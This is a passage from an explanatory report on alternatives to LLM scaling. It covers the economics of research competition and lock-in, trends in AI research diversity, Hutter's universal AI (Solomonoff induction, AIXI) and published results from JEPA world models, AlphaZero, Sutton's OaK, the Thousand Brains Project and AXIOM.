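The effect on an alternative depends on its design. World models built from ordinary neural networks can use the same chips as LLMs. Brain-derived designs may suit these chips less well, because the brain seems to learn through local changes and does not activate the whole network for every input. Even models that differ only slightly from the usual LLM could suffer. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a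 whole passage over several steps instead of adding one token at a time.

In the investment example, if poorly suited hardware doubled the cost of the alternative to $2 billion, the alternative would have to match $3 billion from scaling, and its required chance of success would rise from 3% to 6%.

Hardware also complicates the usual appeal to Sutton's bitter lesson. The methods that have made the best use of growing computing power did so partly because they happened to suit the machines available.

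### Why rivals choose similar projects

A company facing several strong competitors might try something different less often than society would want. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) explains why, using a model in which two companies each choose a research project and the winner takes the whole reward. Society in the model values only the better of the two results, because a second discovery of the same thing adds nothing.

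In a simplified example, two companies compete for a $10 billion prize, which they split if both succeed. Each has a 20% chance of success. If they use the same method, they succeed or fail together, but if their methods are independent, one may succeed where the other fails.

| | Same method | Independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one company succeeds | 20% | 36% |
| Expected value to society | $2 billion | $3.6 billion |
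| Expected value to each company | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |

A company that switches to an unfamiliar method gains $0.8 billion, but its rival gains the same amount without doing anything. If the new method costs an extra $1 billion, neither will switch, even though the switch would be worth $1.6 billion to society.

This result depends on Dasgupta and Maskin's assumption that unusual projects cost more. They note that without the extra cost, both companies would choose projects as different as possible. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise found that neither companies nor society prefer similar projects for their own sake. In AI, other approaches cost more partly because existing software and chips were built for LLMs, so competition probably strengthens the effects of lock-in and the hardware lottery more than it acts alone.

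Dasgupta and Maskin also conclude that winner-takes-all competition makes companies take too much risk. A loser gets nothing whether it came close or failed completely, so each company has a reason to gamble on an exceptional result. This counts against the common claim that competition makes AI companies cautious. But a company can take a large risk on the same method as its rivals, for example by borrowing heavily to build data centres for LLMs.

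Competition has better effects in other models, such as the one in *The road not taken*. There, fiercer competition leads companies to develop a wider variety of projects with less duplication, while having more companies tends to increase both variety and duplication. Economic theory therefore does not settle whether more competition between AI companies would help or harm alternatives to scaling.

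The economist Daron Acemoglu offers a different explanation, based on when inventions become profitable. *Diversity and Technological Progress* (Acemoglu, 2012) observes that until the 2000s carmakers directed nearly all their research at petrol vehicles, although alternatives were widely expected to have a large market later. *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* (Kortum, 2012) uses electric cars to restate the problem. An improvement made before the mass market exists earns little at first, and by the time the market exists, someone else may have replaced it with a better one, so the original inventor never earns much from it. *The world is in the market for some clean-energy breakthroughs* (MIT News) reports that Acemoglu also blames the constant financial pressure companies face to pursue short-term returns.

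Neural networks fit this account. A company that had paid for the crucial work in 1989 would have waited about two decades for GPUs to make it commercially useful, and its patents would probably have expired by then. A theory of intelligence could be even harder to profit from, because competitors can use a published idea without paying its author. In the investment example, an investor who expected to keep only half of the alternative's $50 billion would again need a 6% chance of success instead of 3%.

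### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tested whether AI researchers were converging on fewer subjects. They collected 1.84 million papers posted on the arXiv website up to August 2020 and identified the AI papers by the site's subject categories and by characteristic vocabulary. They then used a statistical program to sort the words in the abstracts into 750 topics. They discarded 193 of these topics as too general or hard to interpret.

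They measured diversity by how evenly papers were spread among topics, by the sum of the differences between topics, and by a combination of the two. The two measures that include evenness rose strongly after 2012 and then levelled off from 2017. The measure based only on difference rose earlier and more smoothly. The pattern was broadly the same when they repeated the analysis with another way of selecting papers, another topic program and equal numbers of papers from each year, though in some versions diversity declined after the plateau.

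AI research stopped becoming more diverse while the field was growing very quickly, but the main results do not show a large fall in diversity.

The differences between companies and universities are clearer. Klinger and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 papers published after 2015 and found that research involving companies was less diverse on every version of every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the computing infrastructure for deep learning. They did less work on symbolic methods, evolutionary algorithms and the social consequences of AI. Their papers also tended to be more influential than academic papers.

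The evidence about individual organisations is weaker. The researchers compared 188 of the most active organisations and estimated the effect of being a company, controlling for how much each had published. On the two measures that account for evenness, all twelve estimates indicated less diversity at companies, but only three were statistically significant at the 5% level. The narrowest organisations included MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley as well as Google and Microsoft. If leading universities show the same pattern, commercial pressure cannot be the whole explanation, though many university researchers collaborate with companies or also work for them.

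These data end more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot show how the LLM boom affected other research. They also leave out work that companies kept secret. And because the data are counts of papers, a cheap theoretical paper counts as much as a project that used thousands of chips.

### Did LLMs take resources from other ideas?

Chollet has argued that LLMs took resources and attention away from everything else. He thinks AI advanced faster around 2015 and 2016, when far fewer people worked on it, because they explored more directions. This is the judgement of someone who knew the field well, but he offers no measure of progress for comparing those years with the LLM era. Critics of the boom also cite Sutton and Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that money for basic research is hard to find. Their remarks circulate mostly as paraphrases, so they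 are weak evidence.

But the boom has also made unproven research easier to fund. Neolabs have raised billions of dollars, some without a product or a public account of their method. GV notes that firms that had backed the established AI laboratories also invested in Flapping Airplanes. Success with LLMs may have persuaded these investors that a better method would be worth an enormous amount. In the investment example, the boom may have raised the $50 billion prize without changing the 2% chance. The alternative would then be the better choice if the prize exceeded $75 billion.

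Both sides could be right, because alternatives to scaling could have more money than before but a smaller share of the total. They could also be getting less research for more money, because the large companies have driven up the price of researchers and chips. If a programme's budget doubles while the prices it pays triple, it can afford two-thirds as much work as before. Famous founders may also find money more easily than unknown researchers with similar ideas.

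The following measurements would help to separate the two accounts.

| What to measure, before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022 | Expected if LLMs crowded out alternatives | Expected if the boom helped them |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on research outside LLMs, adjusted for the cost of researchers and computing | Falls | Rises, even if its share falls |
| Number of experienced researchers working on other designs | Falls as they move to LLM companies | Rises as new groups hire them |
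| Success rate of funding applications from teams without famous founders | Falls for non-LLM projects | Rises for non-LLM projects |
| Share of experimental computing that large companies give to other designs | Falls sharply | Holds steady or rises |

Even if all four fell, that would not prove LLMs were the cause, because researchers might have abandoned other designs because they failed. Interviews with people who changed fields and records of projects that funders rejected could help. The most useful comparison would be between groups that had similar results before 2022 but different access to money afterwards. If the poorly funded groups gave up methods that were still improving, Chollet's complaint would be much stronger.

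## What can a theory of general intelligence tell a builder?

A first-principles programme needs a theory precise enough to build from. The most complete one is universal artificial intelligence, which Marcus Hutter first set out in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It combines a theory of prediction with a theory of decision to define AIXI, an ideal agent that tries to earn as much reward as possible in an unknown environment. One equation specifies AIXI completely, but no computer can run it. A builder can learn from the equation which parts a general agent needs, but has to find workable versions of them elsewhere.

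### Predicting with every possible program

The theory of prediction comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1964. Suppose a machine has seen a string of 0s and 1s and has to predict the next symbol. Solomonoff induction works as follows:

1. Take every program for a universal computer, meaning a computer that can carry out any computation.
2. Keep the programs whose output begins with the observed string.
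3. Give each of these a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is its length in bits, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
4. Add up the weights of the programs that print 0 next and of those that print 1 next, and turn the two totals into probabilities.

In *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, Wan and Mei (2025) give each program p the weight 2^−ℓ(p), where ℓ(p) is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing p by flipping a coin once for each bit. The total weight of a string x, written M(x), is the sum of the weights of every program whose output begins with x. The probability that the bit b comes next is then M(xb)/M(x).

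In this example, the observed string is 010101 and only two programs fit it. Their lengths are invented.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next symbol | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 01 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0 | 8/9, or 89% |
| Print 01 three times, then print 1 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | 1 | 1/9, or 11% |

If the next symbol is 0, the second program no longer fits the data, so the first gets all the weight. In the full theory, infinitely many longer programs also fit the data and share a small part of the weight.

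Solomonoff proved that these predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever a program could compute them. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) puts the sum of the expected squared errors over all predictions at no more than 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the source, plus a constant. Ignoring the constant, the total for a source with a 1,000-bit description is at most about 350. The predicted probability would therefore be off by 0.5 or more at most about 1,400 times on average, however long the series.

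### From prediction to action

AIXI uses the same weights to choose actions. At each step t it acts, then receives an observation o and a reward r. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give the rule for its next action, which in slightly simplified notation is:

aₜ = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜ, rₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘ, rₜ₊ₘ) (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) × Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q)

The parentheses after each max and Σ name what it ranges over. The equation is easiest to read from right to left.

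- Σ(q) 2^−ℓ(q) is Solomonoff's weighting. Each program q is a possible environment, which takes actions as input and prints observations and rewards. The sum includes only programs that reproduce everything the agent has experienced and go on to produce one particular future.
- rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ is the total reward in that future, up to m steps ahead.
- Each Σ(o, r) adds up the observations and rewards that could follow an action, according to their weights.
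- Each max picks the best action at a later step, given what the agent would have seen by then.
- The arg max picks the action to take now, which is the one with the highest expected total.

Veness and colleagues call the weighted programs the learning part and the alternating max and Σ operations the planning part. The theory's most direct design advice is to separate learning from planning in this way.

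The theory also gives a definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), an agent's intelligence is its performance across all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones:

Υ(π) = Σ(μ) 2^−K(μ) × V(μ, π)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and V(μ, π) is the agent's expected total reward there, on a scale from 0 to 1. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

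The weights heavily favour simple environments. Suppose there are only two environments, with descriptions of 3 and 10 bits. An agent that earns all the reward in the first and none in the second scores 0.125. Another agent that earns 90% of the reward in the first and all of it in the second scores 0.113, although most people would call it more capable. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a reason for these weights.

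In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) argue that people trying to build general intelligence can't reliably measure progress without a precise definition of it. Such a measure would help a funder compare programmes that have no products. But Legg and Veness acknowledge that the universal intelligence measure is hard to turn into a practical test, because a computer can only approach the true score gradually.

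### Why nobody can run AIXI

Solomonoff's second step requires a computer to find which programs print the observed data. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them all. A computer can run more programs for longer, so that the total weight it has found rises towards the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that this method can approximate the weighted mixture of environments from below, but not AIXI itself.

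Hutter therefore designed a computable version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits and lets each run for at most t steps per decision. It first checks every possible proof up to a chosen length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. At each decision, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, judged by these estimates, AIXItl does at least as well as any program within the limits that has such a proof.

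Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps. If l is 100 bits, enough for about twelve characters of text, there are roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs to run. Even at one operation per program, a single decision would take about 20,000 times the training compute of the larger model in the earlier scaling-law table. The search for proofs takes even more computation, because a proof about a program is usually much longer than the program.

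Hutter separated the amount of experience an agent needs from the computing time it needs, and his theory is mainly about experience. The theory supports the hope of companies such as Flapping Airplanes that a machine could learn from far less data, but it does not show that the machine could do so in a practical amount of computing time.

### The approximation that learned small games

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation, MC-AIXI. For learning, they replaced all possible programs with a much smaller family of models, each of which predicts the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. Context tree weighting, an algorithm from data compression, combines these models efficiently and gives simpler ones more weight. For planning, they used Monte Carlo tree search, which programs that play the board game Go also use. It samples possible futures instead of examining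 all of them, and takes more samples of promising actions.

The agent was tested on nine small problems without being told the rules. It matched or beat two other general learning programs on every problem where they were compared. The table shows what the agent needed to play four of the games nearly optimally on an ordinary workstation of the time.

| Game | Steps of experience | Futures sampled per decision | Time per decision |
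|---|---|---|---|
| Finding cheese in a maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 seconds |
| Listening for a tiger behind one of two doors | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 seconds |
| Noughts and crosses against random moves | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 seconds |
| Poker with a three-card deck | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 seconds |

The largest problem was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent could sense only its immediate surroundings. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase them after eating a power pill. It also sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

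Veness and colleagues name two main limits of their agent. First, it performs poorly when a short stretch of recent bits is not enough to predict what comes next, so they did not expect it to cope with real images or sound. Second, they made it act at random some of the time, because calculating when to explore, as AIXI does, would have taken too much computation. They also chose how much history the agent used, how far ahead it planned and how often it explored separately for each game.

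MC-AIXI showed that the theory can lead to a working design. But the theory specified only what the two parts should do, and the methods that made them practical to compute came from other fields. The division into these parts is also unsettled. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes a universal agent that directly predicts the reward following an action, without first modelling the environment. A builder who accepts the theory could therefore still doubt whether a general agent needs a world model.

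### Why a powerful predictor cannot be simple

A builder who hopes for a short, elegant algorithm that runs on a real computer and learns almost anything cannot get all of that, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, showed this in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006).

For any computable predictor, one can write a second program that runs it and prints the opposite of each symbol it predicts. The predictor will get every symbol of the resulting sequence wrong. The second program is only slightly longer than the predictor because it adds just a few instructions, so every predictor fails on some sequence about as complex as itself. A predictor able to learn every sequence with a description of up to n bits must therefore be at least about n bits long.

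In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) traces this kind of argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a universal logic of induction. Legg added the link between a predictor's power and its length.

He then proved that we cannot use mathematics to identify the most powerful predictors. Suppose someone could prove that a particular program learns every sequence of up to n bits. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found such a proof, and print the predictor. For large n, this search program would be a short description of a predictor that, by the first result, has no short description. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists for large n. Legg estimates that the limit on n is on the order of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some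 point become mainly experimental.

This rules out a simple, computable algorithm that learns every pattern up to a high level of complexity, but a simple algorithm might still learn the patterns people care about. Legg shows that one small predictor can learn any sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. So the sequences that no simple predictor can learn take an extremely large amount of computation to generate, and a builder may never need to predict one. But Legg's small predictor is useless in practice, because after 100 symbols it has to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each.

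His result also allows a predictor to acquire its complexity from training. The parameters of DeepMind's Chinchilla take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A fairly short training program extracted that information from text, so engineers did not have to write it by hand. This is close to what Sutton recommends in *The Bitter Lesson*.

### How the theory can support scaling

A good predictor is also a good compressor. Arithmetic coding can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the predictor gave it. A token given a probability of one half takes one bit, and a token given 1/1,024 takes ten. The loss that developers minimise in pretraining is therefore the average compressed length of the text, apart from the choice of unit. In the earlier scaling-law table, a hundredfold increase in compute reduces this length from 2.85 bits per token to 2.72.

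Solomonoff's predictor is the ideal compressor. It encodes any sequence with at most ℓ more bits than a predictor whose program is ℓ bits long. An advocate of scaling can therefore argue that each larger LLM compresses better and so comes closer to this ideal, with no need for a new design.

In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, including Hutter and Joel Veness, tested how general this ability is. They gave several compressors one gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original.

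| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip, a general-purpose program | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 |
| PNG, designed for images | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 |
| FLAC, designed for sound | 89.5 | 61.9 | 30.9 |
| Small transformer trained only on Wikipedia | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 |
| Chinchilla | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 |
| Chinchilla, including the size of the model | 14,008 | 14,048 | 14,021 |

Chinchilla's developers trained it mainly on text, but it compressed images and speech better than the programs designed for them. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech.) It processed only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the other programs in the first three rows could use longer stretches. The small transformer, with 3.2 million parameters, did well only on text like its training data and made the other files larger. These results are good evidence that large,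 broadly trained LLMs pick up regularities beyond language.

The last row shows why the comparison with Solomonoff's theory is incomplete. The theory favours short programs, and Chinchilla is 140 times the size of the data it compressed. Delétang and colleagues found that each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra parameters take up more space than they save. An advocate of scaling can reply that we should count the short training program instead of the parameters. Delétang and colleagues describe a way to do this but did not use it, because the model would have to be trained from scratch during both compression and decompression.

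Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried to train networks for universal prediction directly. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, they generated training data by running programs on a universal computer. Larger networks predicted this data better, but the training improved transformers' accuracy on other tasks only slightly. The researchers suggest that LLMs' ability to pick up a pattern from a prompt may be a rough approximation of Solomonoff induction. In *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, Young and Witbrock (2024) propose the stronger hypothesis that transformers approximate it better than any other existing method, and discuss evidence for and against this.

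Later work gives reasons for caution about the comparison. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) points out that the two methods both aim to predict the next symbol but do so differently, and that there is no general mathematical equivalence between them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison outright.

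*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a predictor can be very close to the ideal on average and still fail badly in rare environments. Suppose an environment has a weight of one in a million. The ideal predictor's total error there is on the order of 14, the natural logarithm of a million. If a learned predictor differs from the ideal by 0.01 on the standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, its extra error there can be on the order of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. This is a worst case, but it means a low average loss does not guarantee general ability. The same problem applies to any learned approximation, including one that a theory-led programme might build.

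LLMs also lack two features of AIXI, the ideal agent. AIXI reweights its hypotheses about its environment after every observation, whereas an LLM's parameters stay fixed after training. AIXI also plans for reward, and next-token prediction involves no such planning. Developers add some of it with reinforcement learning, so an advocate of scaling could call the combination a crude AIXI.

Hutter and Legg, who founded the theory, do not treat it as an argument against scaling. They co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which describes universal AI as the theoretical endpoint of machine intelligence. The paper lists continued scaling and a change of paradigm among four possible paths from human-level AGI to superintelligence, and says several could happen at once.

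### The choice of reference machine

All the weights in the theory depend on program length, which depends on the computer chosen to run the programs, called the reference machine. In the earlier example, a different reference machine might need 8 bits for "print 01 forever" and 5 bits for the other program. The probability that the next symbol is 0 would then fall from 89% to 11% on the same data.

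Hutter considers the dependence on the choice of universal computer slight. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so enough data will outweigh the difference. But a translation program of only 20 bits can change a program's weight by a factor of about a million, and a builder with limited data cannot count on having enough to outweigh that.

The problem is worse for an agent, because its actions determine what data it sees. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) constructs reference machines that make AIXI behave absurdly. One makes every action look equally good over a limited planning horizon. Another makes AIXI follow an arbitrary fixed policy as long as the expected reward stays sufficiently above zero. This second machine gives high weight to environments in which any departure from the policy is disastrous, so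 AIXI never tests whether this is true. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* discusses extra exploration as a remedy.

Exploration is also dangerous because some mistakes can't be undone. Hutter imagines an agent whose first action leads permanently to heaven, where every reward is 1, or to hell, where every reward is 0. If a second environment swaps the two outcomes, no agent can be sure of doing well in both. He also notes that a robot may work perfectly until its battery runs out, when it is too late to learn about recharging. Such a robot needs some built-in abilities to survive, which the theory does not specify.

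*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) defends the theory by having the reference machine represent the information the learner already has. It proves that another predictor can do better only to the extent that it has built-in information about the particular data. This gives a principled reason to choose one machine over another, but someone still has to decide what information the learner starts with.

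Sterkenburg doubts that any choice could make the method universal. The mixture of all computable predictors performs nearly as well as any of them, but it is not computable, so no one could use it. He also questions whether the theory justifies Occam's razor and whether it is a useful ideal for machine learning, where the assumptions that make any practical method succeed on some problems make it fail on others.

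Every builder has to make such assumptions. Veness and colleagues assumed that recent bits would be enough to predict the next one. LLM developers get many of their assumptions from a large body of text, and designers of brain-derived systems borrow theirs from neural circuits. A team deriving a machine from Hutter's theory would have to choose its own, and the machine's performance on a realistic budget would depend heavily on that choice.

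## What have the funded alternatives built so far?

Most of the published evidence for the best-funded alternatives comes from work their founders did at Meta and Google. AMI Labs builds on an architecture LeCun developed at Meta, and Ineffable Intelligence builds on DeepMind's game-playing programs. Smaller groups have published results on recognising household objects, playing simple video games and solving puzzles. Several of these approaches have been tested on ARC-AGI, as have LLMs, so those tests are the closest thing to a direct comparison.

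### AMI Labs: predicting a summary instead of pixels

LeCun thinks predicting raw data is a poor way to learn a world model. A system that has to predict every pixel of a video spends much of its effort on details nobody could predict, such as the position of each leaf on a tree. His alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), predicts summaries of the data instead.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained such a system at Meta on more than a million hours of internet video:

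1. They hid patches of each video, and a network called the encoder turned the visible part into a list of numbers, the summary.
2. A second network, the predictor, guessed what the summary of the hidden part would be.
3. Training adjusted both networks to reduce the difference between the guess and the real summary.

With this method, the encoder could make prediction perfect by giving every video the same summary, but the predictions would be useless. To prevent this, the method takes the real summaries from a second copy of the encoder, whose parameters slowly follow those of the first.

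The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm. Given a summary of the scene and a movement of the arm, it predicts the next summary. To use it, they give the robot a photograph of the goal. The system predicts the summaries that would follow from 800 possible movements and finds the ones closest to the photograph's. It repeats the search ten times around the best candidates, makes one movement, and plans again.

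They tested the system, V-JEPA 2-AC, in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The table compares it with Octo, a model that learned to imitate recordings of robots. Each figure is the success rate over 20 trials.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
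| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

With so few trials, a measured rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but V-JEPA 2-AC's advantage over Octo is large on most tasks. The team also tried Cosmos, a model that plans by generating video. It took four minutes to choose each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, and never succeeded in picking up and placing an object.

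The researchers did help the robot in the pick-and-place tasks by giving it photographs of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the system has to infer the direction of each movement from the camera image.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) supports LeCun's main idea more directly. The study trained the same kind of predictor on each of several frozen video encoders, then used the results to plan in a simulated robot task. When the picture was degraded or partly blocked, the planner succeeded in 83 of 180 attempts with the V-JEPA 2.1 encoder, but only once with an encoder trained to reconstruct pixels. The encoders may also have learned from different videos, so the training objective might not explain the whole gap.

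### What the successors added

Meta has continued the work without LeCun. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 kinds of robot. They found a scaling law for the error in the predicted summaries:

L = E + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

Here C is the training compute, E is the error that more compute cannot remove, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The formula was fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters, and it closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models. Investors in this kind of world model therefore have something like the forecasts that make LLMs attractive.

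The forecast for the basic recipe is not very encouraging. With the published constants for real robot recordings, the predicted error falls from about 0.26 at 10²¹ FLOP to 0.23 at 10²² and 0.22 at 10²³, which is almost the floor. Training the models to predict further ahead lowered the floor, so a better method could still reduce the error after more compute stops helping.

Larger models also gained new abilities. In simulation, no model could push an object towards a target until training compute reached about 10²² FLOP. Controlling a real robot, and given only a photograph of the final goal, the largest model succeeded in 67% of grasping attempts, 50% of lifting attempts and 27% of pick-and-place attempts. π0.5, a competing robot model that follows text instructions, succeeded in 5%, 0% and 53% of attempts on the same tasks. The researchers caution against comparing the results directly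 because the models received different instructions and training.

Smaller teams have changed the JEPA design. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises the summary around objects and raises success in simulated robot-arm planning from 35.2% to 86.1%. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains perception, prediction and control together, which raised the success rate on long tasks from 10.9% for earlier JEPAs to 46.2%. *La-JEPA* (2026) reports 95.2% success on 20 simulated tasks in tidy scenes, but 56.5% when the scenes vary at random.

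LeCun's group has also tried to work out when the method should succeed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) reports that the group proved one version recovers the true hidden variables of a scene, such as an object's position and speed, if those variables follow a bell-shaped distribution and the data cover the possibilities evenly. In a test with a simulated two-joint arm, the recovered joint angles closely matched the true ones (an R² of about 0.95, where 1 is perfect) when the arm had explored evenly. When the data came from an arm pursuing a goal, R² never exceeded 0.5. The result is unusually practical for a theory because developers can use it to decide what data to collect, but the need for even exploration is awkward for robotics, since useful robots spend most of their time pursuing goals.

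AMI Labs itself has shown much less. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted in March 2026 that the company had no product or research results. Its co-founder Michael Rabbat later said the company was still researching and building, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Saudi newspaper Okaz, and he gave no timetable for a product.

The company's larger hope is that a world model could also plan in abstract settings, for example by breaking a business goal into steps, but the robot results don't test this. JEPA's success is also weak evidence about world models in general, because many of them, unlike JEPA, generate images. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), for example, uses a transformer to produce up to a minute of video as well as three-dimensional scenes.

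### Ineffable Intelligence: learning without human examples

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build systems that learn from experience and play without imitating people. In his view, a machine's intelligence should come from its own trial and error, whereas LLM developers use reinforcement learning to refine a model that has already learned most of what it ever will.

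His best evidence is AlphaZero, which he and his colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, by playing against itself. For any position, its network estimates how promising each move is and who will win. A search then looks ahead along the promising moves and usually finds better ones than the network would have chosen. After each game, training brings the network's move ratings closer to the search's choices and its predictions of the winner closer to the actual result. The improved network then makes the next search stronger.

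In chess, AlphaZero overtook the leading program, Stockfish, after about four hours of training on thousands of Google's AI chips. In a match of 1,000 games, it won 155 and lost 6. It examined about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, so it had learned which positions were worth examining.

Board games suit this method well because a computer can use the rules to simulate any move perfectly, a program can tell who won, and AlphaZero could play tens of millions of games. In most human work, someone first has to decide what counts as success. Transformer points out that AlphaZero's knowledge of chess would not transfer to another subject, although its way of learning might. Learning this way can also take a great deal of experience. Waymo's driving model has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, while a teenager in Florida needs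 50 hours of supervised driving to get a license.

Ineffable had no product when Transformer described it, so AlphaZero remains a precedent for its approach and not a result of the company's own.

### Sutton's plan for an agent that never stops learning

Sutton shares Silver's emphasis on experience but gives more weight to learning throughout an agent's life. He thinks an LLM has no goal in the world and no way to learn from what happens after it acts. In 2022, he, Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski set out the Alberta Plan, a twelve-step research programme that starts with simple continual learning and works towards an agent that plans with its own model of the world.

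Sutton's later design, OaK (options and knowledge), describes how such an agent could build its own concepts. The agent notices useful features of its experience, such as being next to a door, and sets itself the task of bringing each one about. Solving each task gives it a skill, which he calls an option. The agent then learns what usually happens when it uses each skill, so it can plan with whole skills instead of single movements. This should reveal new features, and the agent repeats the process with those.

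The strongest published result concerns continual learning, one of the parts. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare and colleagues, including Sutton, showed that ordinary neural networks gradually lose the ability to learn. They trained a network on a long series of image-recognition tasks, each with two new kinds of object. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. They fixed this by continually resetting a small number of the network's least useful units, which preserved its ability to learn over thousands of tasks.

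This is good evidence that continual learning needs a change in how networks learn, and that a modest change can help, but it does not show that OaK works. Sutton himself says the design depends on reliable continual learning in deep networks, which researchers do not yet have. Nobody has shown that OaK's full cycle would produce increasingly abstract ideas rather than a long list of trivial skills.

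### The Thousand Brains Project: many small models of the same object

The Thousand Brains Project has one of the more explicit theories among the alternatives. It comes from Jeff Hawkins, who argues that the cortex consists of many similar units, called cortical columns, and that each learns complete models of objects through movement. He thinks LLMs lack such models because they learn from text, without moving through the world or linking what they learn to specific locations in it.

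Its software, Monty, works roughly as the theory describes. A sensor moves over an object, and a learning module records each feature, such as a curve or a colour, together with its location on the object. To recognise an object, the module compares the sensor's input with its stored models and directs the sensor to the location that would best distinguish the remaining candidates. Several modules can sense different parts at once and vote on what the object is.

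*Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) tests how well Monty identifies 77 simulated household objects and their orientations. Monty learned new objects quickly without forgetting old ones, and needed much less computation than the standard vision networks it was compared with. It also coped well with unfamiliar viewpoints, because it recognises objects largely by their overall shape.

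Hawkins believes the brain stores abstract ideas the same way, as features at locations. If he is right, the theory would be relevant to general intelligence, but recognising mugs and tools does not test his claim about abstract ideas.

### Verses AI: choosing actions that reduce uncertainty

Verses AI also starts from a theory of the brain, active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In this theory, an agent keeps a probabilistic model of its surroundings and acts both to bring about what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty. Supporters say LLMs lack both this built-in reason to investigate and a clear record of their uncertainty.

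In *AXIOM* (2025), Heins and colleagues at Verses applied the idea to video games. Their program divides each frame into objects and learns how they move and what happens when they touch. It adds a component when its model can't explain something in a frame, and it updates the model after every frame without gradient descent. It chooses actions that should earn points or give it new information.

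AXIOM learned to play ten games within a limit of 10,000 practice steps each. It generally scored better than two strong reinforcement learning programs and used far fewer parameters than the larger of them. This is a gain in data efficiency, but Verses designed the games, which consist of a few simple shapes moving in regular ways, and AXIOM assumes from the start that the world consists of such objects. The result is therefore stronger evidence for building in the right assumptions than for active inference in particular. It doesn't show whether anyone can write down suitable assumptions for language or for an ordinary street.

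### Flapping Airplanes: learning from less data

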